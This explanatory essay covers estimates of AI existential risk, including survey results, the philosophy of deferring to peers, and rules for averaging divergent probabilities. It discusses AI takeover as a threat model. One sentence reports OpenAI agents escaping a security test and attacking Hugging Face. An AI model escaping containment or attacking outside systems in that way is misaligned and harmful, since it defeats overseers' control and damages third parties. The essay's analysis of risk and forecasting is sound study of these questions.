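# Averaging, Argument and Deference in Estimates of AI Existential Risk

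## What an estimate of AI extinction risk states, and how far estimates differ

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or permanently end human control over humanity's future. Researchers, forecasters and people who work at AI companies often estimate its probability, which many of them call p(doom), and their estimates differ widely. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in December 2024, a quarter of them answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more, including some who answered 100%. Hanania quotes those figures in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* and asks what a non-expert should do with them. He notes that an expert consensus is usually worth trusting, but that experts have not reached one on this question.

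A reader may hear three well-informed people put the risk at 1%, 10% and 90%, and must then decide what to believe. She could average the three estimates, study the arguments and side with whoever argues best, or adopt the estimate of the person whose judgment she trusts most. She could also leave the probabilities alone and combine what the three people advise her to do. Averaging makes sense only if all three are answering the same question, and people who give such estimates are often answering different ones.

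### Credence, odds and deference

A credence is the probability, from 0 to 100%, that a person assigns to a claim. Nobody can check a credence about human extinction against a long run of past cases, as an insurer can with the risk of house fires. Paul Christiano co-invented the method of training chatbots on human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In lectures he gave in Toronto in November 2026, published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he acknowledged that he had no quantitative model or set of comparable cases, and that any number would express somebody's subjective opinion.

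Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a harsher conclusion from the same fact in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay they reposted in 2026. They argue that because probabilities usually come from some grounded method, people give a guess more authority than it deserves when it is written as a percentage. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, responds to this kind of complaint in *FAQ*. She grants that the forecasts are rough, but points out that a government deciding whether to rush a technology or regulate it is relying on a guess about the future anyway. Both can be right, since a policymaker who rejects every stated probability still acts on an implicit one.

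Odds express a credence as the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For a probability *p* the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), so 1% is odds of 1 to 99, 10% is 1 to 9, and 90% is 9 to 1. Odds make clear some differences that are easy to miss in percentages. Estimates of 0.01% and 1% are less than one percentage point apart, but the odds at 1% are about a hundred times those at 0.01%. The odds grow 11-fold from 1% to 10%, and 81-fold from 10% to 90%.

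An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what could possibly be similarly bad to extinction. The usual answer is a world in which people are alive but no longer decide anything important and cannot get that power back. Christiano gives a concrete version in his definition of an AI takeover, in which AI systems make the important decisions on Earth as humans do now, and a US president who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, but one that killed nobody would still count.

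Deference means adopting or moving toward someone's view because they hold it, rather than because of their reasons. Suppose an engineer, Maria, spends a month studying the arguments about AI and estimates a 30% risk of extinction. That is her independent impression, the credence she reaches from the evidence and arguments alone. Then she learns that four colleagues, who she thinks know as much and reason as well as she does, all estimated near 5%. She still can't find a flaw in her own reasoning, but because all four disagree with her, she lowers her estimate to 12%. That is her all-things-considered credence, which also takes into account what others believe. She has learned no new argument about AI, so the whole drop from 30% to 12% is deference. If a journalist asks for her estimate, she can honestly give either number.

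### Estimates from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and successful forecasters, described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills, within five years, more than a tenth of the people alive when it begins. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the answers under two assumptions about AI progress. If progress is slow, and AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, and AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the figures for the same years are 1%, 5% and 10%.

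The 2% and 10% figures each assume one kind of progress, so a forecaster who wants an overall credence must also say how likely each kind is. Someone who accepted both figures and thought no other future possible would arrive at 4% if she gave rapid progress a 25% chance, and at 8% if she gave it a 75% chance.

Individual safety researchers have given higher estimates for shorter periods. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, published his estimate in September 2026, and the Los Angeles Times reported it in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). A note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives estimates from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris.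 Christiano's estimates come from the lectures and from two September figures reported in Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). At the low end are forecasts made by AI systems, in a project that Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)*.

| Estimate by | Event | Horizon | Condition | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median panel expert | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | Slow progress to 2030 | 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
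| Median panel expert | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | Rapid progress to 2030 | 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI forecasters | AI kills about a billion people | 2050 | None stated | Under 5% | Harford |
| Christiano, September | Catastrophic loss of control | One year; three years | None stated | 4%; 15% | Infobae |
| Christiano, November | AI takeover | None stated | Fastest possible development | About 50% | Christiano and Wiblin |
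| Hubinger | Extinction | Ten years | None stated | Over 10% | Los Angeles Times |
| Shlegeris | Misaligned AI ends normal life, through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as war | One year | None stated | Maybe 20% | Wennerberg |
| Irving | Extinction | None stated | None stated | About 50% | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Williams | Extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |

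The people in the table are not a representative sample of any group. Irving gave his figure in a series of filmed interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research, which admits that it found people through its own contacts and that those with something to say were more likely to agree to take part, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

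Christiano has given estimates of 4%, 15% and about 50%, which don't contradict each other because they cover different periods and conditions. The first two differ only in horizon, with 4% for one year and 15% for three. That puts 11 points of risk in the second and third years, which fits his remark in November that much of the danger lies further out. The 50% estimate assumes that the world builds AI as fast and as easily as it can. He doesn't expect that and hopes the true probability is much lower, though he still calls the risk over the next three years high. He also gave two figures in 2023. Fortune's *AI has a '10 or 20% chance' of conquering humanity* (2023) quoted him, from a single interview, at 10 to 20% for a takeover with many or most humans dead and at up to 50% for "doom" shortly after AI reaches human level.

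Estimates tend to lose their time horizons and conditions when people repeat them. Rob Wiblin, introducing Christiano's lectures, first says that the risk may be as high as 50% without significant additional precautions, but a few lines later he writes of reducing it from 50% and omits the condition. Hubinger's estimate was for the next decade, but *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), in The Irish Times, gives the same percentage for the period up to the next football World Cup and credits it to an Anthropic "whistleblower". Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but the Los Angeles Times quotes no percentage from him. The Irish Times column seems to have combined Coxon's date with Hubinger's percentage.

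### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. In October 2023, 2,778 of them took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported the results in a journal two years later. The survey is now too old to show current opinion, but it is still useful for studying how wording affects answers, because randomly chosen groups received different versions of the extinction question.

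Everyone first had to assume that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers will exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes. The worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". It got a median of 5% and a mean of 9%; the mean is higher because a minority gave large numbers. Each respondent then got one of three direct questions:

- The general version concerned the chance that progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5%, and 47% of respondents answered 10% or more.
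- The second version concerned the same outcome through human inability to control advanced AI. The median was 10%, and 51% answered 10% or more.
- The third was the general version with a limit of 100 years. The median was 5%, and 41% answered 10% or more.

Losing control of AI is only one way for AI to bring about the outcome, so the outcome can't be more likely by that route than by all routes together, yet the median estimate for that route is twice as high. This is probably because people answer in round numbers. When 47% of a group say 10% or more, the median falls on 5%, but when 51% do, it jumps to 10%, so a difference of four points in the share of respondents makes the risk look twice as high.

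A different change of format had a much larger effect. In an experiment that Grace discusses, respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly six orders of magnitude lower. Grace doubts that this undermines her medians, because to her knowledge the effect has been found only once, and someone who means one in a million would round to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. Her argument seems right for the median but is weaker for the lowest answers, and she allows that many of the 0% and 1% answers may stand for tiny fractions of a percent.

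Grace also concedes that nobody knows which outcomes the respondents had in mind. Some wrote in about dangers other than extinction, so a newspaper that reports the 5% as "a 5% chance of extinction" probably overstates what they meant.

The results of the December 2024 survey were published in September 2026 and cover 1,580 respondents. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), answers to the general question now had a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Much of the rise in the median from 5% to 10% is the same rounding effect. Across the three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, compared with about 47% in 2023 when each version is weighted by the number of people who answered it. The new mean of 18.3% is not comparable with the old 9%, which belongs to the five-outcome question. Only about a tenth of the researchers invited replied,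 and those at the leading AI companies, which now publish less, are probably underrepresented.

### Different events, horizons and conditions

Harford explains that Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his studies of expert prediction, requires a forecast to have a deadline and an event that people can objectively check. Most statements about AI extinction lack at least one of these, and those that have both don't match each other. The mean of Hubinger's 10%, Williams's 70% and the panel's 2% is about 27%, but whichever source one trusts, that figure isn't the probability of anything, because the three estimates cover different things. One covers ten years, one covers three years without regulation, and one covers the rest of the century with slow progress and counts disasters that nine-tenths of humanity would survive.

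The same forecasters can give very different estimates for different events. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people selected for high accuracy in earlier short-range forecasting tournaments) put the chance of AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2.1% and the chance of AI extinction at 0.38%, figures that The Irish Times repeats. Some apparent disputes may arise because the estimates are for different events. One person could consistently hold both Shlegeris's credence of 20% within a year and Christiano's of 4%, because Shlegeris counts wars and other collateral damage that disrupt ordinary life.

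Estimates can also disagree when their headline numbers match. Extinction by AI within ten years would almost certainly also be a catastrophe of the panel's kind before 2050, so Hubinger's estimate implies a probability of more than 10% for that catastrophe. The median expert gives it 5% even if progress is rapid. Someone who saw only "over 10%" from Hubinger and "10%" from the panel would think they agreed. Some of the gap may be due to recent news, since the panel answered before July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a security test and attacked the company Hugging Face.

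Differences between the questions can't explain most of the spread, though. Respondents to the December 2024 survey answered nearly identical questions in the same month, yet the lower quartile of their estimates was 1% and the upper quartile was 25%, a 33-fold difference in odds. Half of the respondents gave estimates outside that range.

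## The case for averaging across many informed people

Two respondents to the December 2024 survey of AI researchers might know the field equally well and still give estimates of 1% and 25%, without either being able to show that the other made a mistake. Epistemic modesty is the view that a person should give their judgment little or no more weight than that of equally well-placed people. If this view is right, both respondents should revise their estimates, probably by a lot.

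### The equal weight view

Philosophers usually approach the problem through cases much simpler than AI. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines splitting a restaurant bill evenly among five friends, with a 20% tip. He works out in his head that each share is $43, and a friend gets $45. In years of dividing bills this way, the two have usually agreed, and when they disagreed, each was right equally often. Neither has drunk more wine than the other tonight or feels unusually sure. Christensen thinks he should clearly become less confident of $43, and should probably give the two answers about equal credence.

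Philosophers call the friend an epistemic peer. In Elga's (2007) *Reflection and Disagreement*, a person's peer is someone she would expect, before thinking a question through, to be as likely as she is to be right if they disagreed. His equal weight view is that this earlier expectation should determine how confident she is once they disagree. With a peer, she should be 50% confident that she is right. If the day turns out hot, and she already thought her friend would be wrong in 80% of their hot-weather disagreements, she can be 80% confident that she is right.

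Elga argues for giving a peer's judgment equal weight with an example about horse races. Two friends judge a long series of close finishes without learning the results. Suppose one of them could reasonably be 70% confident of being right whenever they disagreed. After 100 disagreements, she would expect to have been right about 70 times and would conclude that she was the better judge. But she would have reached that conclusion only by siding with herself each time, without learning who won any race. The argument is good, provided she had no earlier reason to think herself better.

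Thomas Kelly, another philosopher, objects that the two sides may not be in the same position. If $43 is correct, he sees no reason why the person who added correctly should change her mind. Christensen replies with a case in which 17 other diners, all better at arithmetic than she is, get $45. He argues that she would be unreasonable to stay just as sure of $43, even if it later proved correct, because she had strong evidence that she had made a mistake and no way to tell from her own reasoning that she hadn't.

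People don't always have to meet in the middle. If the friend says each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill, Christensen can largely ignore her. He has checked his answer against the total, a much more reliable method than mental arithmetic, and she evidently hasn't. But he can't argue that she is wrong because the answer is $43, since that uses the disputed calculation to decide who made the mistake. Likewise, a researcher who puts AI existential risk at 50% may discount a colleague's 1% because the colleague has spent only one afternoon on the question, but not merely because 1% seems far too low to her.

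Estimating AI risk is more like forecasting than arithmetic, but disagreement can still matter even if thin evidence allows several reasonable answers. Christensen considers two doctors who weigh the same test results differently. One is 65% confident in a diagnosis that calls for an excruciating treatment, and the other is 35% confident in it. The first doctor can hardly tell the second that 35% is just as reasonable and then order the treatment anyway. In 2007 Christensen mostly assumed that any body of evidence supports a single best credence, though he argued that disagreement would matter even without that assumption. He has since told the interview site 3:16 that he now regards whether there is a single best credence and how to respond to disagreement as pretty much separate issues.

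The diners and the weather forecasters count as peers because they have long records of calculating bills and forecasting weather. But nobody has a record of predicting human extinction, so anyone who calls two people peers on AI risk is relying on less direct evidence, such as their knowledge of AI or their accuracy on other questions.

### Lewis's argument for deferring almost completely

In 2017 Gregory Lewis, a researcher on catastrophic biological risks, argued for a much stronger form of modesty. He held that in virtually all cases the opinions of a person's peers and superiors should largely determine her credence, and that her own conviction should count only as one peer's opinion.

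He begins with an outsider, Oliver, who knows nothing about trees. Oliver knows that Adam is 80% confident that a tree is an oak, that Beatrice is 40% confident, and that they are peers who have already told each other all their reasons. Oliver has no ground for favoring either of them, so he should say 60%. Adam and Beatrice know everything that Oliver knows, so they should say 60% too. Adam's 80% already reflects what he makes of the leaves and bark, so averaging doesn't ignore that evidence. If he then raises the average because the leaves look so convincing, he counts his own reasons twice.

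We can measure the gain from averaging by scoring each credence by the square of its distance from the truth, which is 1 if the tree is an oak and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better. If the tree is an oak, Adam scores 0.04 and Beatrice 0.36, an average of 0.20, and the midpoint of their credences scores 0.16. If it isn't, they score 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40, and the midpoint scores 0.36. The midpoint beats their average score by 0.04 either way, but it doesn't beat the better of their two scores. Anyone who could tell in advance who would score better should follow that person, so the case for averaging depends on nobody being able to tell.

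Lewis then adds more people. Scientists with a poor thermometer average many readings because the error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. The average of 10 readings has about a third of the error of a single reading, and the average of 100 has a tenth. This holds only if the errors are independent and scatter around the true value. If the thermometer always reads two degrees too high, the average will also be two degrees too high.

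On most subjects, some people also know far more than the person asking. Lewis compares her judgment to a sundial and theirs to an atomic clock, and nobody with both would average the two readings. His working rule is therefore to find the plausible experts on a question, believe what they agree on, and have little confidence in any answer if they don't agree.

Lewis recommends following an idealized consensus, which is not quite the same as a raw average of expert opinion. He imagines a population of perfect reasoners who all hold the same correct credence. Overnight, each of them loses some information or picks up some bias, and in the morning they disagree and can't remember their original credence. They could work back toward it by looking at how their opinions are now spread. If the least damaged reasoners lean one way, the original credence probably lay further in that direction, and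 if one group has an obvious bias, they can correct for it. Lewis thinks that people who disagree should treat their opinions in the same way, giving no special weight to their own.

People who reject an expert consensus often say the experts are biased. Lewis asks why they would be any less biased themselves. Ideology may distort professional economists' views, but it distorts amateurs' views as well, and the professionals still know more economics. Others believe they have an argument the experts have missed. They should estimate what the experts would think after hearing it, and the best way to find out is to publish it. If hardly any of the experts change their minds, the argument was probably weaker than it looked.

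### What an outlier on AI risk should do

Elga accepts that when 99 peers have judged a question independently, their views should swamp someone's own, just as they should if all 99 got a different answer from that person's to a sum. Suppose a safety researcher's own study of the arguments leads her to 90%, while the estimates of her 99 peers average 18%, close to the mean in the December 2024 survey. If she averages all 100 estimates, she ends up just under 19%. An engineer who starts at 0.01% and averages with the same 99 people ends up at about 18%.

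The researcher has cut her estimate to about a fifth, and the engineer has multiplied his by almost 1,800. Modesty therefore requires a far larger proportional change from people who are nearly certain that AI is safe than from people who predict doom. The figures depend on using the mean, and some other averages would give both of them a lower result.

The researcher could reply that her peers haven't understood the arguments, but this is harder to maintain now that the main arguments about AI takeover have been public for more than a decade. Many survey respondents may still never have read them closely. If she has good evidence of that, the equal weight view allows her to discount their estimates, because the evidence is independent of the disagreement itself. She would still have to explain why she discounts the estimates of people who have read the arguments closely and still put the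 risk at 5%.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

So far the case for modesty rests on an intuition about symmetry. A theorem that Robert Aumann proved in 1976 seems to give it mathematical support. It needs two assumptions:

- The two people have common priors, meaning that they would have held the same credences before either of them learned anything, and both know this.
- They have common knowledge of rationality. Each updates correctly on evidence by Bayes' rule, each knows that the other does, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

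Under these assumptions two people cannot knowingly disagree. If their credences in some claim are common knowledge, those credences must be equal.

To prove this, let *M* be everything that is common knowledge between Anne and Ben, including the fact that Anne's credence in the claim is *a* and Ben's is *b*. Anne also has private information, and *M* leaves open several possibilities for what it is. Her credence is *a* under every one of them, because *M* includes the fact that it is *a*. The probability of the claim given *M* is an average over those possibilities, so it is also *a*. The same reasoning applied to Ben gives *b*. Since they share a prior, and a prior assigns only one probability to the claim given *M*, *a* = *b*.

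The theorem guarantees agreement, but the agreed estimate need not lie between the original ones. Suppose Anne and Ben each see a different coin land heads. Each reports a 50% credence that both coins landed heads. Each then realizes that the other must have seen heads, since someone who had seen tails would have reported 0%, and both move to 100%. Averaging would have left them at 50%. Lewis mentions this case and admits that splitting the difference isn't quite the right rule for peers.

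People who estimate AI risk know each other's estimates and still disagree, so at least one of the assumptions must fail for them. The economist Philip Trammell illustrates this with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has thought about the danger from AI for decades, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who thinks the danger is much smaller. People who side with Yudkowsky sometimes say that Zuckerberg hasn't engaged with the arguments, but that can't fully explain the disagreement. If both assumptions held, merely learning each other's credences would have led Zuckerberg to raise his or Yudkowsky to lower his until they agreed. Zuckerberg remains unpersuaded even though he knows that Yudkowsky has studied the subject for longer, and his doubt is some evidence against Yudkowsky's view.

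When the assumptions fail, no theorem determines how far anyone should move. Trammell thinks that how to act on the intuition for modesty in such cases is basically an unsolved problem. Still, knowing more is not enough to justify a lasting public disagreement. A person must also think that her starting assumptions or reasoning are better than the other person's, and the other person usually thinks the same about his own.

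### Who counts as a peer

The average depends on whose opinions go into it, and on AI risk the plausible groups are far apart. The superforecasters of 2022 gave 0.38%. The median machine learning author in December 2024 gave 10% on a broader question, which is about 29 times the superforecasters' odds. Several safety researchers give 50% or more. The general public is by far the largest group and knows the least about the subject.

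A modest person who weights the groups still has to choose the weights, and her choice can matter more than anything she decides about the arguments. Even if the superforecasters and the authors had answered the same question, the average would be 1.3% with nine-tenths of the weight on the superforecasters and 9% with nine-tenths on the authors.

Elga's way of choosing makes it very easy for people to avoid changing their views. He imagines Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of politics who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong on nearly all of it. So even before considering abortion, Ann expects Beth to be less reliable than she is, and therefore doesn't count her as a peer on the question. Disagreements about AI risk often look like this. Someone who puts the risk at 50% and someone who puts it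 at 1% usually also disagree about how soon AI will surpass people, whether training produces dangerous goals, and whether governments would react in time. Each could cite those disagreements as a reason not to count the other as a peer, and neither would have to change their estimate.

Elga denies that this lets people ignore disagreement, since they rarely agree with their own side about everything and would still have to change their views considerably in many disputes. Lewis argues that nobody should treat a peer as less reliable because of disagreement on the disputed question itself. He gives the example of a crank who has a bad proof about infinite sets, finds that mathematicians all reject it, and concludes that mathematicians are fools. His critics reply that getting things wrong is some evidence of unreliability. That is true, but it is very weak evidence on a question as contested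 as AI risk, because nobody yet knows who is wrong.

Others doubt that people can identify peers without examining the arguments. Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on Lewis's essay, thinks deciding who is a peer takes a lot of information and often means studying the question itself. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* reports that the philosopher Jonathan Matheson, who defends equal weight, also finds peers harder to identify in everyday disagreements than in idealized ones. Matheson accepts the skeptical conclusions that follow.

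Choosing experts is especially hard for AI because the question spans several fields. Machine learning researchers know how the systems work, but they have no special knowledge of war, politics or how institutions respond to a crisis. Lewis discusses a similar case from the early days of rocketry. Astronomers dismissed space travel, and they were right about the acceleration it needed, but they weren't experts on whether a rocket could produce it. He considers a remedy in which a person works out for herself which considerations matter and how they connect, then defers to the relevant experts on how much weight each deserves. Someone estimating AI risk could ask machine learning researchers how capable AI will become, and ask other experts how governments would handle it.

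Selection adds a further bias. People go into AI safety partly because they already think the risk is high, so a high average among safety researchers partly reflects who joined. Lewis largely discounts the high rate of belief in God among philosophers of religion for the same kind of reason, since believers are more likely to choose the subject. Selection can also lower estimates, because someone who expects AI to kill everyone has a reason not to build it. The people who do build it are therefore probably more optimistic than equally informed people who chose other work. When a commenter raised AI risk as a problem for his view, Lewis said he would weigh degrees of expertise, which he admitted was tricky, and was willing to move toward the more skeptical AI researchers.

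### Trammell's rule for unusual communities

Trammell offers a test for how much to trust a community with unusual beliefs. He wrote it for effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can and take AI risk unusually seriously. Unlike outsiders, a member who has watched the community for years knows how it came to its beliefs. She should move toward the community's views if its members started with ordinary views and changed them after studying the question, but toward what everyone else thinks if their views were unusual from the beginning.

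He explains why with a small model. Half of a population are skeptics, who start with a credence of 1/3 in some claim, and half are enthusiasts, who start at 1/2. A researcher investigates the claim, with a 1/10 chance of finding evidence that justifies an increase of 1/6, a 1/10 chance of finding evidence that justifies a decrease of 1/6, and an 8/10 chance of finding nothing. Afterward she announces a credence of 1/2. An outsider can't tell whether she is a skeptic who found evidence for the claim or an enthusiast who found nothing, but the second is eight times as likely. Since there is only a 1/9 chance that she found evidence, the outsider raises his own credence by 1/9 of 1/6, or 1/54. If he is a skeptic, he goes from 33% to 35%.

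Someone who knows that she began as a skeptic can raise his credence by the full 1/6, which takes him from 33% to 50% if he is a skeptic himself. Someone who knows that she began as an enthusiast shouldn't change his credence at all. Both heard the same announcement as the outsider, but they can reasonably draw different conclusions from it because they know her history.

Suppose two safety researchers both estimate the risk at 20%. One joined the field at 2% and changed her mind after two years of work, while the other has been at 20% since joining. A colleague who knows this should give the first estimate more weight than an outsider would, and the second less. To apply this rule to the whole field, one would want to know what most of its members believed before they joined and why they changed their minds. But researchers don't always change their minds because they learned something.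 The philosopher William MacAskill has described what felt like social pressure in the effective altruism movement to hold high estimates of AI existential risk, and he worries that he would think very differently if he had been among other people. If such pressure moved the first researcher from 2% to 20%, her change of mind deserves no extra weight.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who also rejects pooled credences as a guide to action, objects that a community can be unusual from the start and still turn out to be right. Effective altruists were open to science-fiction possibilities before they had studied them closely, and several have since come true. Ngo suggests that this record should earn them more trust. Trammell answers that everyone else can see the same record, so a member who gives it more weight than outsiders do needs to know something about it that outsiders don't.

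Some outsiders have changed their minds because of that record. A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot* used to think it ludicrous to forecast human-level AI by 2047, but now thinks the safety community was right about AI progress and even underestimated it. The commenter treats the level of risk as a separate debate, which seems correct. A good record of forecasting AI progress is evidence about future progress, but much weaker evidence about whether advanced AI will turn on people. Insiders also have less of an advantage in forecasting progress than they did, now that anyone can watch AI improve.

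Another reader thought that Trammell was giving the community too little weight, because its members reason much as he does and their conclusion is therefore a good guide to what he would conclude with more time. Deferring to them is a sensible way to save time, but it doesn't correct mistakes he shares with them. Trammell concedes that his rule is hard to apply and that people who use it will disagree about the results. He also says that members should be somewhat suspicious if it leads them to side with their own community on most controversial questions.

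### Whether modesty undermines itself

Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, raises a problem for the equal weight view. Many philosophers reject it, so anyone who holds it and counts those philosophers as peers has to become less confident in it. Lewis admits that views like his are in a minority among experts on the theory of knowledge. He responds by being modest about everything except modesty itself, which he concedes is inelegant.

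Elga proposed a similar exemption in 2010. In *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, Christensen (2026) finds it hard to justify, because philosophers arrive at theories of rational belief by the same fallible thinking they use for everything else. He argues instead that a person can lose confidence in the theory that modesty is rational and still keep forming beliefs modestly. He imagines older students persuading a modest student that rational people trust their own minds and ignore evidence that they might be mistaken. She now suspects that her modest credences are irrational, but it is still reasonable for her to keep them.

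That sounds paradoxical, and many philosophers deny that anyone can reasonably hold a belief that she thinks is irrational. Dorst (2019) argues in *Modest epistemology* that this must be possible. He holds that disagreement with peers gives people a reason to reconsider their beliefs only because they can reasonably be unsure whether they are thinking rationally, and that if they can be unsure, beliefs like the student's can be reasonable too. Another of Christensen's examples makes this easier to accept. Someone does a calculation in a sealed chamber and then learns that it has too little oxygen for clear thinking. She should doubt her answer whatever she believes about rationality, because people short of oxygen often get sums wrong. Similarly, a researcher has a reason to doubt her estimate if it is five times the average among equally well-informed people, even if philosophers never agree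 on a theory of disagreement.

### Whether anyone follows it

Ngo also points out that people who endorse strong modesty don't practice it, which he thinks is fortunate because it lets them do useful work. He hasn't seen any of them give a principled account of when to act on their own judgment against most of the other 8 billion people on Earth.

Lewis seems to follow his own advice on at least one subject. He describes himself as pretty much an atheist, but he puts the probability that God exists at about 10%, because some very intelligent and well-informed people are believers. When others don't follow his advice, that may be their mistake rather than a fault in the view. A review of experiments on five kinds of task counted 45 studies in which people gave too little weight to what others knew, and four in which they gave it too much.

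Modest people can also seem immodest because they may still argue for their own views. Christensen notes that a philosopher can advocate a position, and even regard it as her own, without being confident that it is correct. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for his own theories of the economy because he thinks the profession needs people to explore different ideas. But Sumner says that if he were made dictator, he ought to carry out the policy that most economists favor. A safety researcher with an independent impression of 90% could spend her career developing the case for 90% and still use a figure near 19% when deciding whether to save for retirement.

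Ngo's demand for a principle is harder to meet. Lewis doesn't think anyone should defer to 8 billion people, since most of them are neither experts nor peers on most questions. But this answer requires him to decide who the experts and peers are, and on AI risk he has no rule for deciding that everyone in the dispute would accept.

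## Which average to take

People who agree on whose estimates to count still have to choose how to average them, and that choice can change the answer more than tenfold. The argument for averaging doesn't show which average to use. In the oak tree example, the midpoint of Adam's 80% and Beatrice's 40% was certain to score better than the two did on average, but those scores used squared errors. Many forecasters instead use a log score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a person gave to what happened, so lower is again better. On the log score, the estimate with the largest guaranteed gain over the pair's average score is 62%, which comes from taking the geometric mean of their odds.

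### Four rules applied to five estimates

Suppose five people put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 25% and 90%, all for the same event and period. Pooling means combining their probabilities into one. Let *p*₁ to *p*ₙ be the estimates and *o*₁ to *o*ₙ the corresponding odds.

- The mean is (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ)/*n*. Here it is 121.1% divided by 5, or 24.2%.
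- The median is the middle estimate when they are in order, which is 5%.
- The geometric mean of odds is *G* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*), which is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds. The five odds are about 0.001, 0.01, 0.053, 0.33 and 9, so *G* is about 0.069. Converting back with *G*/(1 + *G*) gives 6.5%.
- Extremizing raises the pooled odds to a power *d* above 1, which pushes the result away from 50%. With *d* = 1.5, the odds of 0.069 become 0.018, or 1.8%.

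The table gives these results, and what happens to them when one or two of the estimates change.

| Rule | Original five | Lowest becomes 0.0001% | Highest becomes 99.9999% | Highest and lowest dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 24.2% | 24.2% | 26.2% | 10.3% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.5% | 1.7% | 41% | 5.3% |
| Extremized, *d* = 1.5 | 1.8% | 0.2% | 37% | 1.3% |

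When the most optimistic person lowers her estimate from 0.1% to 0.0001%, the arithmetic mean falls by only 0.02 points. The geometric mean of the odds falls to about a quarter of what it was, because her odds have fallen a thousandfold and the fifth root of 1,000 is about 4. One very confident person can therefore move the geometric mean as far as she likes in either direction. She can't do that to the arithmetic mean, but the highest estimate heavily influences it, and here the 90% alone supplies 18 of the 24.2 points.

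The choice of average matters much less on most other forecasting questions. The researcher Jaime Sevilla, who recommends the geometric mean of odds as a default, found that it usually stays within three percentage points of the arithmetic mean if all the estimates lie between 10% and 90%. Estimates of AI risk are often far below 10%, so this finding often doesn't apply to them.

### What each rule assumes

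The mean is appropriate when the estimates are rival hypotheses, only one of which is right. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes a case in which one expert has taken all the evidence into account and the others have nothing to add, but nobody can tell which expert it is. If that were true of the five people above, there would be a one-in-five chance that the right figure was 0.1%, a one-in-five chance that it was 1%, and so on, so the overall probability of catastrophe would be the mean of the five estimates.

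The philosopher Toby Ord often prefers the arithmetic mean when the probability will inform a decision. He imagines choosing between a sure gain of 10 and a gamble that pays 500 if it succeeds. Two experts put the chance of success at 10% and 0.1%. Their arithmetic mean is 5.05%, which gives the gamble an expected value of about 25. The geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of only about 1%, and an expected value of about 5. If the second expert had said 0.0000001%, the geometric mean would favor the sure gain even if the prize were a thousand times as large. Ord finds that crazy, since the first expert still thinks the gamble has a 10% chance.

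One reply is that a well-calibrated expert would only give such a tiny probability if she had overwhelming evidence, such as having seen how a coin landed. Ord answers that scientists often report a minuscule number from a model without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. He seems right, and a forecast of human extinction is harder to check than most scientific models.

The geometric mean of odds suits people who are all reading the same evidence and make random errors. Suppose the evidence supports 1%, and two people get the odds wrong by a factor of ten in opposite directions, so that they say 0.1% and 9.2%. The geometric mean of their odds gives 1%, because the errors cancel, while the ordinary mean of their probabilities is 4.6%. An estimate near zero has more room to rise than to fall, so random error raises the mean but not the median. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability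 Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) gives this effect as one cause of average probabilities being too close to 50%.

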